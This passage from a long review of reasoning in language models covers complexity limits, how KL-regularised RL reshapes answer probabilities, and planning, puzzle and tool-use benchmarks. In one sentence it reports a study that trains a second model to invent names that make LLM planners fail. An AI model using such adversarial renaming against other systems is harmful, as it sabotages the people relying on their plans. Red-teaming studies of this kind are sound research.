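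None of these results settles whether TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, and a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't separate them either. Experts disagree about how soon such a proof will come. Fortnow doesn't expect one in his lifetime (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026), whereas Aaronson feels that one is not far off (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026).

One of the new results bears on a smaller claim by Merrill and Sabharwal, that about n tokens can't be enough for every context-free language, the kind of nested grammar that programming languages use, unless someone finds a way to parse them in roughly n² time. The fastest known parsers rely on matrix multiplication. Aaronson reports that OpenAI has proved the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so these parsers need about n^2.25 steps, and a quadratic parser would have to use a different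 method.

### Possible weights and trained weights

These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with the right weights. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that the constructions don't show that training would find those weights. The limits hold for any weights, so training can't overcome them. A base model and its RL-trained counterpart have the same layers, so they face the same limits, and writing out steps extends what both can compute in the same way. RL may still teach a model to write the steps that a hard problem needs.

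In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) turn the limit into a test for trained models. A task's ceiling is the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. They prove that a model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling once its trace is replaced with anything that doesn't depend on the trace's content, such as filler tokens, however the model was trained. The result doesn't require the trace to make sense to a reader, so it is compatible with the maze models that did well after writing logs of the wrong maze.

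They trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, to multiply out lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. With a trace, the models solved every length. When the researchers erased the trace, accuracy dropped to chance, even after RL with GRPO and two other algorithms. For the hardest version, which uses a set of 60 rearrangements of five objects, chance was the highest accuracy predicted without a trace. At logarithmic precision, that prediction again depends on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹.

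He and colleagues also tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, where erasing the trace lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. The best accuracy possible on these problems in one pass is unknown, and it can't be inferred from this drop, because a model that has learned to read its answer from a trace may do worse without one than a model trained to answer immediately. Shuffling the trace's sentences didn't lower accuracy, but the order of the steps may still have mattered, because the model had already written them in order and the finished trace often contained the answer.

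The theorems don't give the number of hops that a particular model can manage, either. They guarantee only that there is a limit, and a model with several dozen layers can do a good deal of serial work before reaching it. GPT-6 Astra's success at chaining four or five facts in one pass therefore doesn't conflict with them.

### What reward does to the probabilities

With a penalty like the one in *Tülu 3*, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values, it's possible to calculate where RL would end up if it worked perfectly. Let π(y | x) be the probability that a model answers question x with text y, including the trace. Starting from a base model, training tries to maximise

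> average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_base)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible distribution is

> π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) ÷ Z(x)

where r is the reward and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective shows why. The objective for one question becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*), and only the second term depends on π. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*.

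If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, every right answer gains the same factor over every wrong one:

> odds of success after training = odds before × exp(1/β)

A β of about 0.145 multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1,000. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, its odds go from 1:99 to 1,000:99, which is a success rate of about 0.91. A success rate of one in a million rises only to about one in a thousand. The relative frequencies of the right answers stay the same, so if the base model uses one correct method nine times as often as another, the ideal trained model does too. This is close to sharpening, except that the answers that gain probability are the ones the checker accepts.

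The penalty can be far weaker than in this example. With *Tülu 3*'s reward of 10, the factor is exp(10/β). Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, list a β of 0.001 among their settings but leave the penalty out of the training objective. If that β were applied, a reward of 1 would give a factor with 435 digits, enough to turn a one-in-a-million success into a near certainty. In recipes like this, something other than the penalty must limit training.

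### The sampling barrier

The formula uses the reward of every possible answer, but real training uses only the rewards of the answers it samples. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate before training | Ideal success rate with a factor of 1,000 | Chance of a success in 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
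| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.0016 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.000016 |

If the model's success rate on a question is 0.01, a few more visits to the question will probably produce a right answer for GRPO to reinforce. If the rate is one in a million, 1,000 visits would have only about a 1.6 percent chance of producing a right answer, unless the model improved in the meantime.

This is the basis for the view that RL can't take a model beyond what its base model can already produce, a limit some researchers call an "invisible leash". In its strict form, the argument is about support, the set of answers to which a model gives a probability above zero. The formula multiplies the base model's probabilities, so an answer with zero probability in the base model still has zero probability after RL.

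The strict form rarely applies, because a transformer gives every token, and therefore every sequence of tokens, a nonzero probability. Exact zeros arise mainly when the sampling software discards unlikely tokens. A tiny probability for one exact text doesn't mean much, because even an ordinary 1,000-token solution would have a probability of less than one in 10⁴⁵ if each token had a probability of 0.9. The relevant figure is the combined probability of all the texts that the checker would accept. Whether that is too small depends on how many samples the developers' budget allows.

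The budget also depends on when the reward arrives. Pan and colleagues describe step-level rewards, which score a solution after each reasoning step. These can reinforce good early steps even when every attempt ends in a wrong answer, but they need something that can judge the steps.

The formula also treats each question separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one question can make the model worse at another. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and the second 0.1 percent. Average pass@1 has risen from 10 to 45 percent. With 100 samples per problem, though, the starting model would almost certainly have solved both, while the trained model has only about a 10 percent chance of solving the second. Coverage has dropped from nearly 100 percent to about 55.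 Wang and colleagues suggest that this kind of polarisation explains why some studies find lower pass@k after RL when k is large. The ideal distribution would never show such a loss, since it raises the odds of success on every question that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

### How reliable steps add up

Sharing weights across problems can also get a model past the sampling barrier, because practice on problems it sometimes solves may help with those it never solves. If a solution takes n steps that must all be right, and each step is independently right with probability p, the chance of success is pⁿ.

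| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.000014 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.077 |

If a model's reliability on each step rises from 80 to 95 percent, its success rate on a 50-step problem rises from one in 70,000 to one in 13. At 80 percent, RL on the whole problem would have almost no successes to reinforce, even though the model would get single steps right four times out of five.

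Wang and colleagues tested this with four invented systems of calculation. In one, a state is three letters, and combining two states means adding the positions of their corresponding letters in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and wrapping around to A after Z. For example, combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 updates, using only problems with one operation, then gave them problems with two to five operations.

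A starting model had failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6 percent of these problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60 percent. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with the number of operations. The product of the single-step success rates tracked success on whole problems, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Before training, some Llama and Gemma models had shown little connection between the two.

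This is good evidence that practice on short problems can carry over to longer ones, but it doesn't show that the starting models had no chance of solving them. Zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent. Wang and colleagues give the example of a five-step problem with a 30 percent chance of success at each step, or 0.24 percent overall. A model would have a nearly three-in-four chance of failing such a problem 128 times in a row. Most of the starting models had also been instruction-tuned, so the experiment provides little evidence about true base models. The average reward began near zero even on single operations, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to format the answer correctly.

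Treating mistakes as independent is also a simplification. A model will succeed more often than the product of its per-step success rates if it notices and corrects its mistakes, or if its mistakes cluster in the same attempts. For example, a model that misunderstands the rules in a fifth of its attempts and otherwise gets everything right succeeds 80 percent of the time, however long the problem is. Training can then help by making the misunderstanding rarer, but the gain won't compound as problems get longer.

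The training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously done well, while the Qwen models declined much less.

Wang and colleagues call solving these additional problems a new capability, even though they attribute it to existing skills becoming more reliable. That fits a definition of ability that requires reliable success on new cases. If any success rate above zero counted as an ability, the models would have had this one from the start, and almost no training could ever add a new ability.

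## Tests of decomposition, planning and search

Researchers test finished systems on tasks that each target one component of reasoning: altered school mathematics for decomposition, stacking blocks or routing lorries for planning, and puzzles for search. These tests measure how a particular product does on particular problems, which theorems about what a transformer could compute don't predict. Scores have risen steeply since 2024. They are good evidence of what the systems can do, but much weaker evidence of which part of the training made them able to do it.

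### Decomposition: school mathematics with altered questions

By 2024 the best models solved about 95 percent of the GSM8K problems, which had been public for three years. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. The steps stay the same, so a model that solves a problem by breaking it into parts should do equally well on every version.

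They also changed the number of clauses in the questions. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which reduces the cost to $24. A second added clause takes 25 percent off any bill above $10, which reduces it to $18.

Each question in the last set includes a clause that doesn't affect the answer. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

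| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers alone lowered scores only slightly. Critics argued that these drops aren't statistically significant if one treats the original and altered questions as two separate samples, and Mirzadeh and colleagues grant that this follows from the critics' assumptions. The extra clauses hurt the small models badly. Gemma's score fell from 79.1 to 68.1 percent with one clause and to 41.8 percent with two, and Mirzadeh and colleagues interpret the accelerating decline as a sign of pattern matching. But the clauses aren't equally hard, since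 the discount applies only after the whole bill has been worked out. The score of o1-preview hardly fell, so even in 2024 not all language models had this weakness.

Every model made errors when irrelevant clauses were added. Some of these errors are debatable. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful person might leave the donated items out, as o1-preview did. Other errors are clear. When asked what Liam should pay now, given that prices were 10 percent lower last year, o1-preview calculated last year's bill of $261.90 instead of the current bill of $291. The models could carry out the steps of a problem but were poor at judging which steps it required. School exercises rarely contain a number that the pupil doesn't need, so a model trained on thousands of them may learn to use every number it finds.

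GPT-4o and o1-mini score nearly the same in every column, although OpenAI presented only o1-mini as a reasoning model. A model can therefore break up a school problem without o1's kind of training. The paper's one training experiment used imitation, not RL. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause slightly improved its performance on such problems but worsened it on problems with two extra clauses.

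### Planning with disguised names

Planning problems are easy to grade because a program can carry out the plan and check whether it reaches the goal. PlanBench, a benchmark from the group behind the maze experiments, includes 600 problems in which a robot hand must rearrange three to five blocks in 2 to 16 moves. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules but replaces the words with unrelated ones, so that picking up a block becomes "attack". A third version uses random strings. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planning program, which treats names as labels, but a model that relies on training text about stacking blocks should do much worse on the renamed versions.

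Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati ran the tests in the week after o1's release and reported them in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). These are the percentages of problems solved without a worked example in the prompt.

| System | Ordinary names | Unrelated words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 56.6 | 19.1 | not tested |
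| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 | 37.3 |
| Fast Downward (planning program) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Before o1, no model reached 5 percent on the disguised problems, even with an example. GPT-4 reached only 10 percent when the prompt explained how to translate the words back. o1-mini did slightly worse than Llama with ordinary names and far better with disguised ones. Something in how OpenAI built o1-mini helped it follow rules in wording it had never seen.

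The ability was still narrow. o1-preview solved 23.6 percent of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 moves. When Valmeekam and colleagues made the goal impossible, it identified the problem as unsolvable 27 percent of the time and produced a full but useless plan 54 percent of the time.

A model that scores lower on a disguised problem could still be able to plan. Song and colleagues list the "content effect", the tendency to reason worse about abstract or unfamiliar material, among the biases that models share with people. Disguising a problem is therefore informative mainly when the model passes.

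Models now solve much harder problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared models with planning programs on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including block-stacking problems with up to 477 blocks. Any valid plan counted, regardless of length. The models had no tools, while the planning programs had 30 minutes per task on one processor core.

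| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (standard planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Several of the plans ran to more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's ran to 1,729. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 trailed the planning programs most in a domain about planetary rovers, where they solved 16 and 14 of the 45 tasks, while LAMA solved 34. An earlier paper, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), compared nine language models with Fast Downward and also found them weak when a plan has to coordinate limited resources. The planning programs also still take far less computation to run.

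A model can sometimes recognise a planning domain even when its names are disguised. Gemini's traces show that it often worked out from the structure alone that a task was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, or one of three other familiar domains, but it never identified the remaining four. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen much further in the domains it didn't recognise. By the paper's figures, the number of tasks it solved fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. Some prompts give the domain away more directly. The one printed in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) renames "on" to "pred7" and "stack" to "act3", but the file it supplies still opens with a comment describing a blocks planning domain.

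Names can also hurt planning more than random strings. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) describes a second language model, trained with GRPO to invent names that make a planner fail, and reports that these names defeat even strong planners on tasks that remain solvable. So current models can plan without help from familiar words, but unlike planning programs, they are still affected by the words used.

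A valid plan doesn't show that the model searched for it, either. On the block tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This strategy always works without trying alternatives.

### Tower of Hanoi and the dispute over collapse

The best-known test of search is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of n disks, the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to rebuild the stack on another peg. Before the largest disk can move, the n − 1 disks above it must go to the spare peg, and afterwards they must go back on top of it:

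> moves(n) = 2 × moves(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. Researchers can therefore make the task longer without changing its rules.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), by a team at Apple, tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, checking every move with a simulator. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to near zero at around eight or nine. Close to that point, the models' reasoning traces became shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. In another puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. The models mostly failed with three pairs, which takes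 only 11 crossings. The team concluded that reasoning models don't develop problem-solving skills that generalise.

Lawsen (2025) made three main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. Long solutions run into output limits, and some models stop early; one broke off with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, yet Apple counted failures on such puzzles against the models. And when Lawsen asked for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

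The objection about River Crossing was right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. Output limits explain less of the models' failures. At Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, ten disks need about 10,000 tokens, and the models had 64,000. With eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reported no truncated answers when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models were retested on Hanoi. The program is good evidence that the models know the algorithm, but it is a textbook example that they could have memorised, and writing it is a different skill from carrying out its steps.

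*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. That takes about 200 crossings but little thought, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and this can repeat until everyone is across. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences work.

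As in the 100-pair crossing, a simple rule fixes each move in Hanoi, so once a model knows the rule, the puzzle tests whether it can apply it hundreds of times without a slip. Slips alone can produce what looks like a collapse. R1 solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disk puzzles and practically none with nine disks. One mistake in about 150 moves would account for the 18 percent and would leave about 3 percent with nine disks, or less than one success in the 25 attempts the team made at each size. But slips can't explain everything, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth move with twelve.

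The same problem affects a larger test from April 2026, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues gave nine kinds of puzzle to six systems, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that accuracy often dropped by more than half beyond some level of difficulty. They argue that a model following an algorithm would decline gradually, and that an abrupt drop therefore suggests shallow heuristics. But by their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, occasional errors alone would cause an abrupt drop. A model that gets 99.9 percent of moves right would solve 77 percent of eight-disk puzzles but only 2 percent of twelve-disk puzzles. Their finding that progress on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others is better evidence of narrow skill.

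### Search and error correction from outside the model

A program can also run the search and use the model only to suggest steps and judge partial solutions. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao et al., 2023) introduced this method and tested it on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. The program prompted GPT-4 for possible next steps, had it rate whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, kept the five most promising partial solutions and continued from those.

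With the same weights, GPT-4 solved 4 percent of 100 hard games using ordinary step-by-step prompting and 74 percent using the tree. It could evidently propose and judge steps well enough, but it didn't keep track of alternatives and return to them by itself. The program did that, so the 74 percent is a score for the model and the program together.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did something similar for Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their program makes a fresh call to a model for every move and passes on only what that move requires. It discards answers with warning signs, such as a broken format, and samples until one move is k votes ahead of any other. If the model picks the right move with probability p and has one wrong alternative, the right move wins the vote with probability

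> pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

A model that is right on 99 percent of moves would almost certainly make an error within a few hundred moves if it worked alone. If it instead voted on each move until one answer led by three votes, it would have about a 34 percent chance of finishing all million moves without an error. Requiring a lead of four votes would raise that chance to about 99 percent. The system did finish without an error, and Meyerson and colleagues report that fairly small models without reasoning training were good enough. The researchers had decided beforehand what counted as a step, so the experiment did not test whether the model could find the decomposition itself.

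Scores on planning tests can also reflect help from outside the model. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) paired o1 with a program that checks plans, which raised its score and guaranteed that any plan the system accepted was correct. Ordinary language models working in a loop with such a checker had already reached 82 percent on part of the original blocks test, while the best unaided one scored 62.6 percent on the full set. Anyone crediting a high planning score to training therefore has to rule out the use of a checker first.

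### Results from late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing all the components together. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that when the benchmark was released in March, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The rise is strong evidence that language models can explore and plan in unfamiliar settings. The gap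 of nearly 30 points between Astra's two scores came entirely from the software around the model.

In mathematics, the evidence now extends from altered school questions to unsolved research problems. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). About 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). A model can't recall the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, so these results are stronger evidence of multi-step reasoning than any benchmark with an answer key. The model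 solved or made progress on fewer than one in ten of the problems, which shows that its ability has limits, although these problems had defeated specialists.

Open-ended work is harder for the models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Staying with a first attempt is a failure of search, though these models search well in games and proofs, where it is clear when an attempt has failed.

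### Why the scores don't isolate reinforcement learning

The tables above don't show how much of the gains came from RL. GPT-4.1 solved 20 planning tasks and GPT-5 solved 205, and Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement is probably due to GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning. They may well be right, but GPT-5 is a later model that may also differ in size and data, and it writes much more before it answers. The amount of writing can differ greatly between models. In the PlanBench tests, 100 problems cost $0.65 with GPT-4o and $42.12 with o1-preview. Anand and colleagues note that, across the field, a gain may come from the prompt, retrieved documents, a checker or the structure of the benchmark, and that published comparisons seldom separate these.

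Shojaee and colleagues came closer than most to isolating the effect of RL, by comparing related models with equal token budgets. On easy puzzles the versions without long reasoning traces did as well or better, on medium ones the reasoning versions did better, and on hard ones both failed. A larger budget therefore can't explain the whole advantage on medium puzzles. But neither pair of models isolates RL. One pair was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, so both versions had the same training. The other was DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and R1's training included fine-tuning on worked solutions as well as RL. The researchers say it isn't clear whether reasoning models' gains on mathematics come from more exposure to benchmark data, more computation per answer or RL.

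Isolating the effect of RL requires testing the same model on the same problems before and after the training. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen models and 40 kinds of computer-generated mathematics problem. It trained the models on easier versions, such as counting the rectangles that the sides and diagonals of an octagon can form, and tested them on harder ones, such as the same question for a twelve-sided figure. RL clearly helped on the harder versions, though less as the problems became more complex.

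The models did much worse when a problem required two skills that they had practised separately. For example, training on the greatest common divisors of whole numbers and on the roots of polynomials brought only limited gains in finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. RL brought little or no improvement when the familiar method stopped working and the problem needed a new one. Wang and colleagues' models had managed to chain operations that they had practised singly, but each chain repeated one kind of operation, whereas Sun and colleagues required the model to merge two different methods.

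## Tool use and programs built around a model

A model can rely on other software for some steps of a problem. It can write a calculation for an interpreter to run, query a search engine, or work inside a program that splits the task and calls the model on the pieces. A program of this last kind ran the tree search that helped GPT-4 with the Game of 24. Developers have taught models to use tools by prompting, supervised fine-tuning and RL, so skilled tool use doesn't show that a model was trained with RL. Tools and surrounding programs also make it harder to tell what the model can do on its own.

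### One problem, step by step

When a tool-using model writes the marker that ends a call, the software around it pauses the model, runs the call, pastes the result into the text and lets the model continue. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) give an example from a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to use Python. In the problem, a polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, and all its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon can exist.

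1. **Thought.** The angles that the sides span at the centre must add up to a full turn. Writing x for a ÷ (a + b), the model gets m·arcsin(x/2) + n·arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π. It sees no way to solve this by algebra and decides to check every pair numerically.
2. **Call.** It writes a short program that goes through all 10,000 pairs and looks for a change of sign, which means that the equation has a solution in between.
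3. **Result.** The interpreter returns 940.
4. **Next thought.** The model accepts 940 and gives it as the answer.

The model turned the geometry into an equation, and the interpreter ran the search. Writing out checks for all 10,000 pairs, at 20 tokens each, would have taken 200,000 tokens, and Lin and Xu allowed 16,384. A person could avoid the search by proving that the polygon exists exactly when one number is at most 5 and the other is at least 7, which gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs. The interpreter therefore replaced some mathematical reasoning as well as the arithmetic.

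### Prompting alone

The early methods needed no training. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, a few worked examples with steps written in Python. In one, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The example sets `bagels = 5` and `bagel_cost = 3`, multiplies them and subtracts the product from 23, without stating the answer. Codex wrote similar programs for new questions, and an interpreter ran them to get the answers.

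On the GSM8K school math problems, Codex solved 72.0 percent by writing programs and 65.6 percent by writing out ordinary steps. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits, the scores fell to 61.2 and 23.1 percent. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, Codex had written nearly the same steps for the large numbers as for the small ones, so its main trouble was arithmetic, not breaking the problems into steps.

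Codex solved only 23.2 percent when it had to write the program and then state the answer without an interpreter, close to the 19.7 percent it got with no steps at all. The 49-point gap between this result and the one with an interpreter overstates the interpreter's contribution, because a line such as `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` contains no result for the model to read back, so Codex had to do all the arithmetic when it answered. The gain of 6.4 points over ordinary steps is a fairer measure. It shrank to 2.4 points when Codex answered each question 40 times and the most common answer was used. The method also depends on skill with code. An older OpenAI model that was weak at programming did worse with programs than with ordinary steps.

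*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) extended prompting to a loop of thoughts, actions and observations. PaLM-540B, a Google model, was given a few hand-written examples of thinking, searching Wikipedia, reading the result and thinking again. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more articles, the loop got 27.4 percent right, slightly less than the 29.4 percent for written reasoning without search. On Fever, a fact-checking test, it got 60.9 percent, against 56.3 percent without search. In a hand-checked sample of HotpotQA failures, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 percent without search and none with it, but the share due to mistakes in reasoning rose from 16 to 47 percent with search, partly because the model got stuck repeating itself.

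ReAct beat systems trained by imitation or RL on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, by 34 percentage points. *ReAct* credits the interleaving of thought and action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this and attributes the performance to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, lowered performance.

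### Learning to call tools from ordinary text

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to call tools without people labelling where the calls should go. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and a large collection of web text. GPT-J proposed places in the text for calls to a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator or a question-answering system. The researchers ran the calls and kept those whose results made the next words easier to predict:

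> loss without the result − loss with the result ≥ threshold

The loss is high when the model gives the actual next words a low probability. The first term is the lower of the loss with no call and the loss with a call but no result, so a call can't qualify just because its wording helps predict the next words. In "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", a calculator result of 0.29 just before "29%" makes the figure much easier to predict. Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the useful calls inserted.

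On three sets of sentences with a missing fact, the new model beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 points, and also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. With tool calls disabled, it did about as well as the original GPT-J. Fine-tuning had taught the model when and how to call the question-answering system, another language model that supplied the facts.

### Reinforcement learning with tools

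When RL includes tools, each attempt contains the tool calls and their results, but the checker usually scores only the final answer. Lin and Xu describe several such systems from 2025. One of them, Search-R1, leaves retrieved text out of the training update because the model didn't write it.

A model that can't form a working tool call gives RL few successes to reinforce. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) reports that the gains from RL depend strongly on what the starting model already knows about tools. Small or poorly prepared models often don't benefit, and good fine-tuning data alone can produce strong results.

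In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same search tool and instructions. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions, and another to imitate expert solutions to the same 200. They then counted how many of 100 test problems of each kind a model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Test problems | Starting model | After imitation | After RL |
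|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

A question in the last row might ask for the nationality of a film's director, which requires finding the director first. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL enlarged what the model could do on such questions, but the evidence for this is weak. RL gained five of these questions and lost one, while in mathematics, which the training didn't cover, it gained three problems and lost three. A model that fails 64 times could also still have a true success rate of up to about 4.6 percent. On a single attempt, the starting model did slightly better than the RL-trained model, with 36.3 percent against 33.5 percent. The evidence that RL did better than imitation is stronger. The RL-trained model solved nine of these questions that the imitation-trained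 copy missed, and the copy solved only one that the RL-trained model missed. Imitation had narrowed the model's searches to about 15 different sequences of queries per question, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after RL.

RL can also change how a model uses a tool without changing its accuracy. Lin and Xu wanted their model to call Python earlier, so they first added a small reward for early calls, but training collapsed. When all eight attempts at a question are right, GRPO can compare them only by this bonus. It divides the small differences by their standard deviation, which magnifies them, so about half the right answers count as failures. Adding a limited bonus after the GRPO calculation prevented the collapse. The model then made its first call after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000 and averaged 3.3 calls per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy on a 2025 mathematics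 contest stayed the same.

### What an interpreter adds within a token budget

Lin and Xu also argue that an interpreter frees RL from the "invisible leash" of the base model. Suppose a solution requires the output of a function that gives an unpredictable string of m bits for each input. A model with access to the function can call it, while a model without access has to guess:

> P(solution in text alone) = P(solution with the tool) × 2⁻ᵐ

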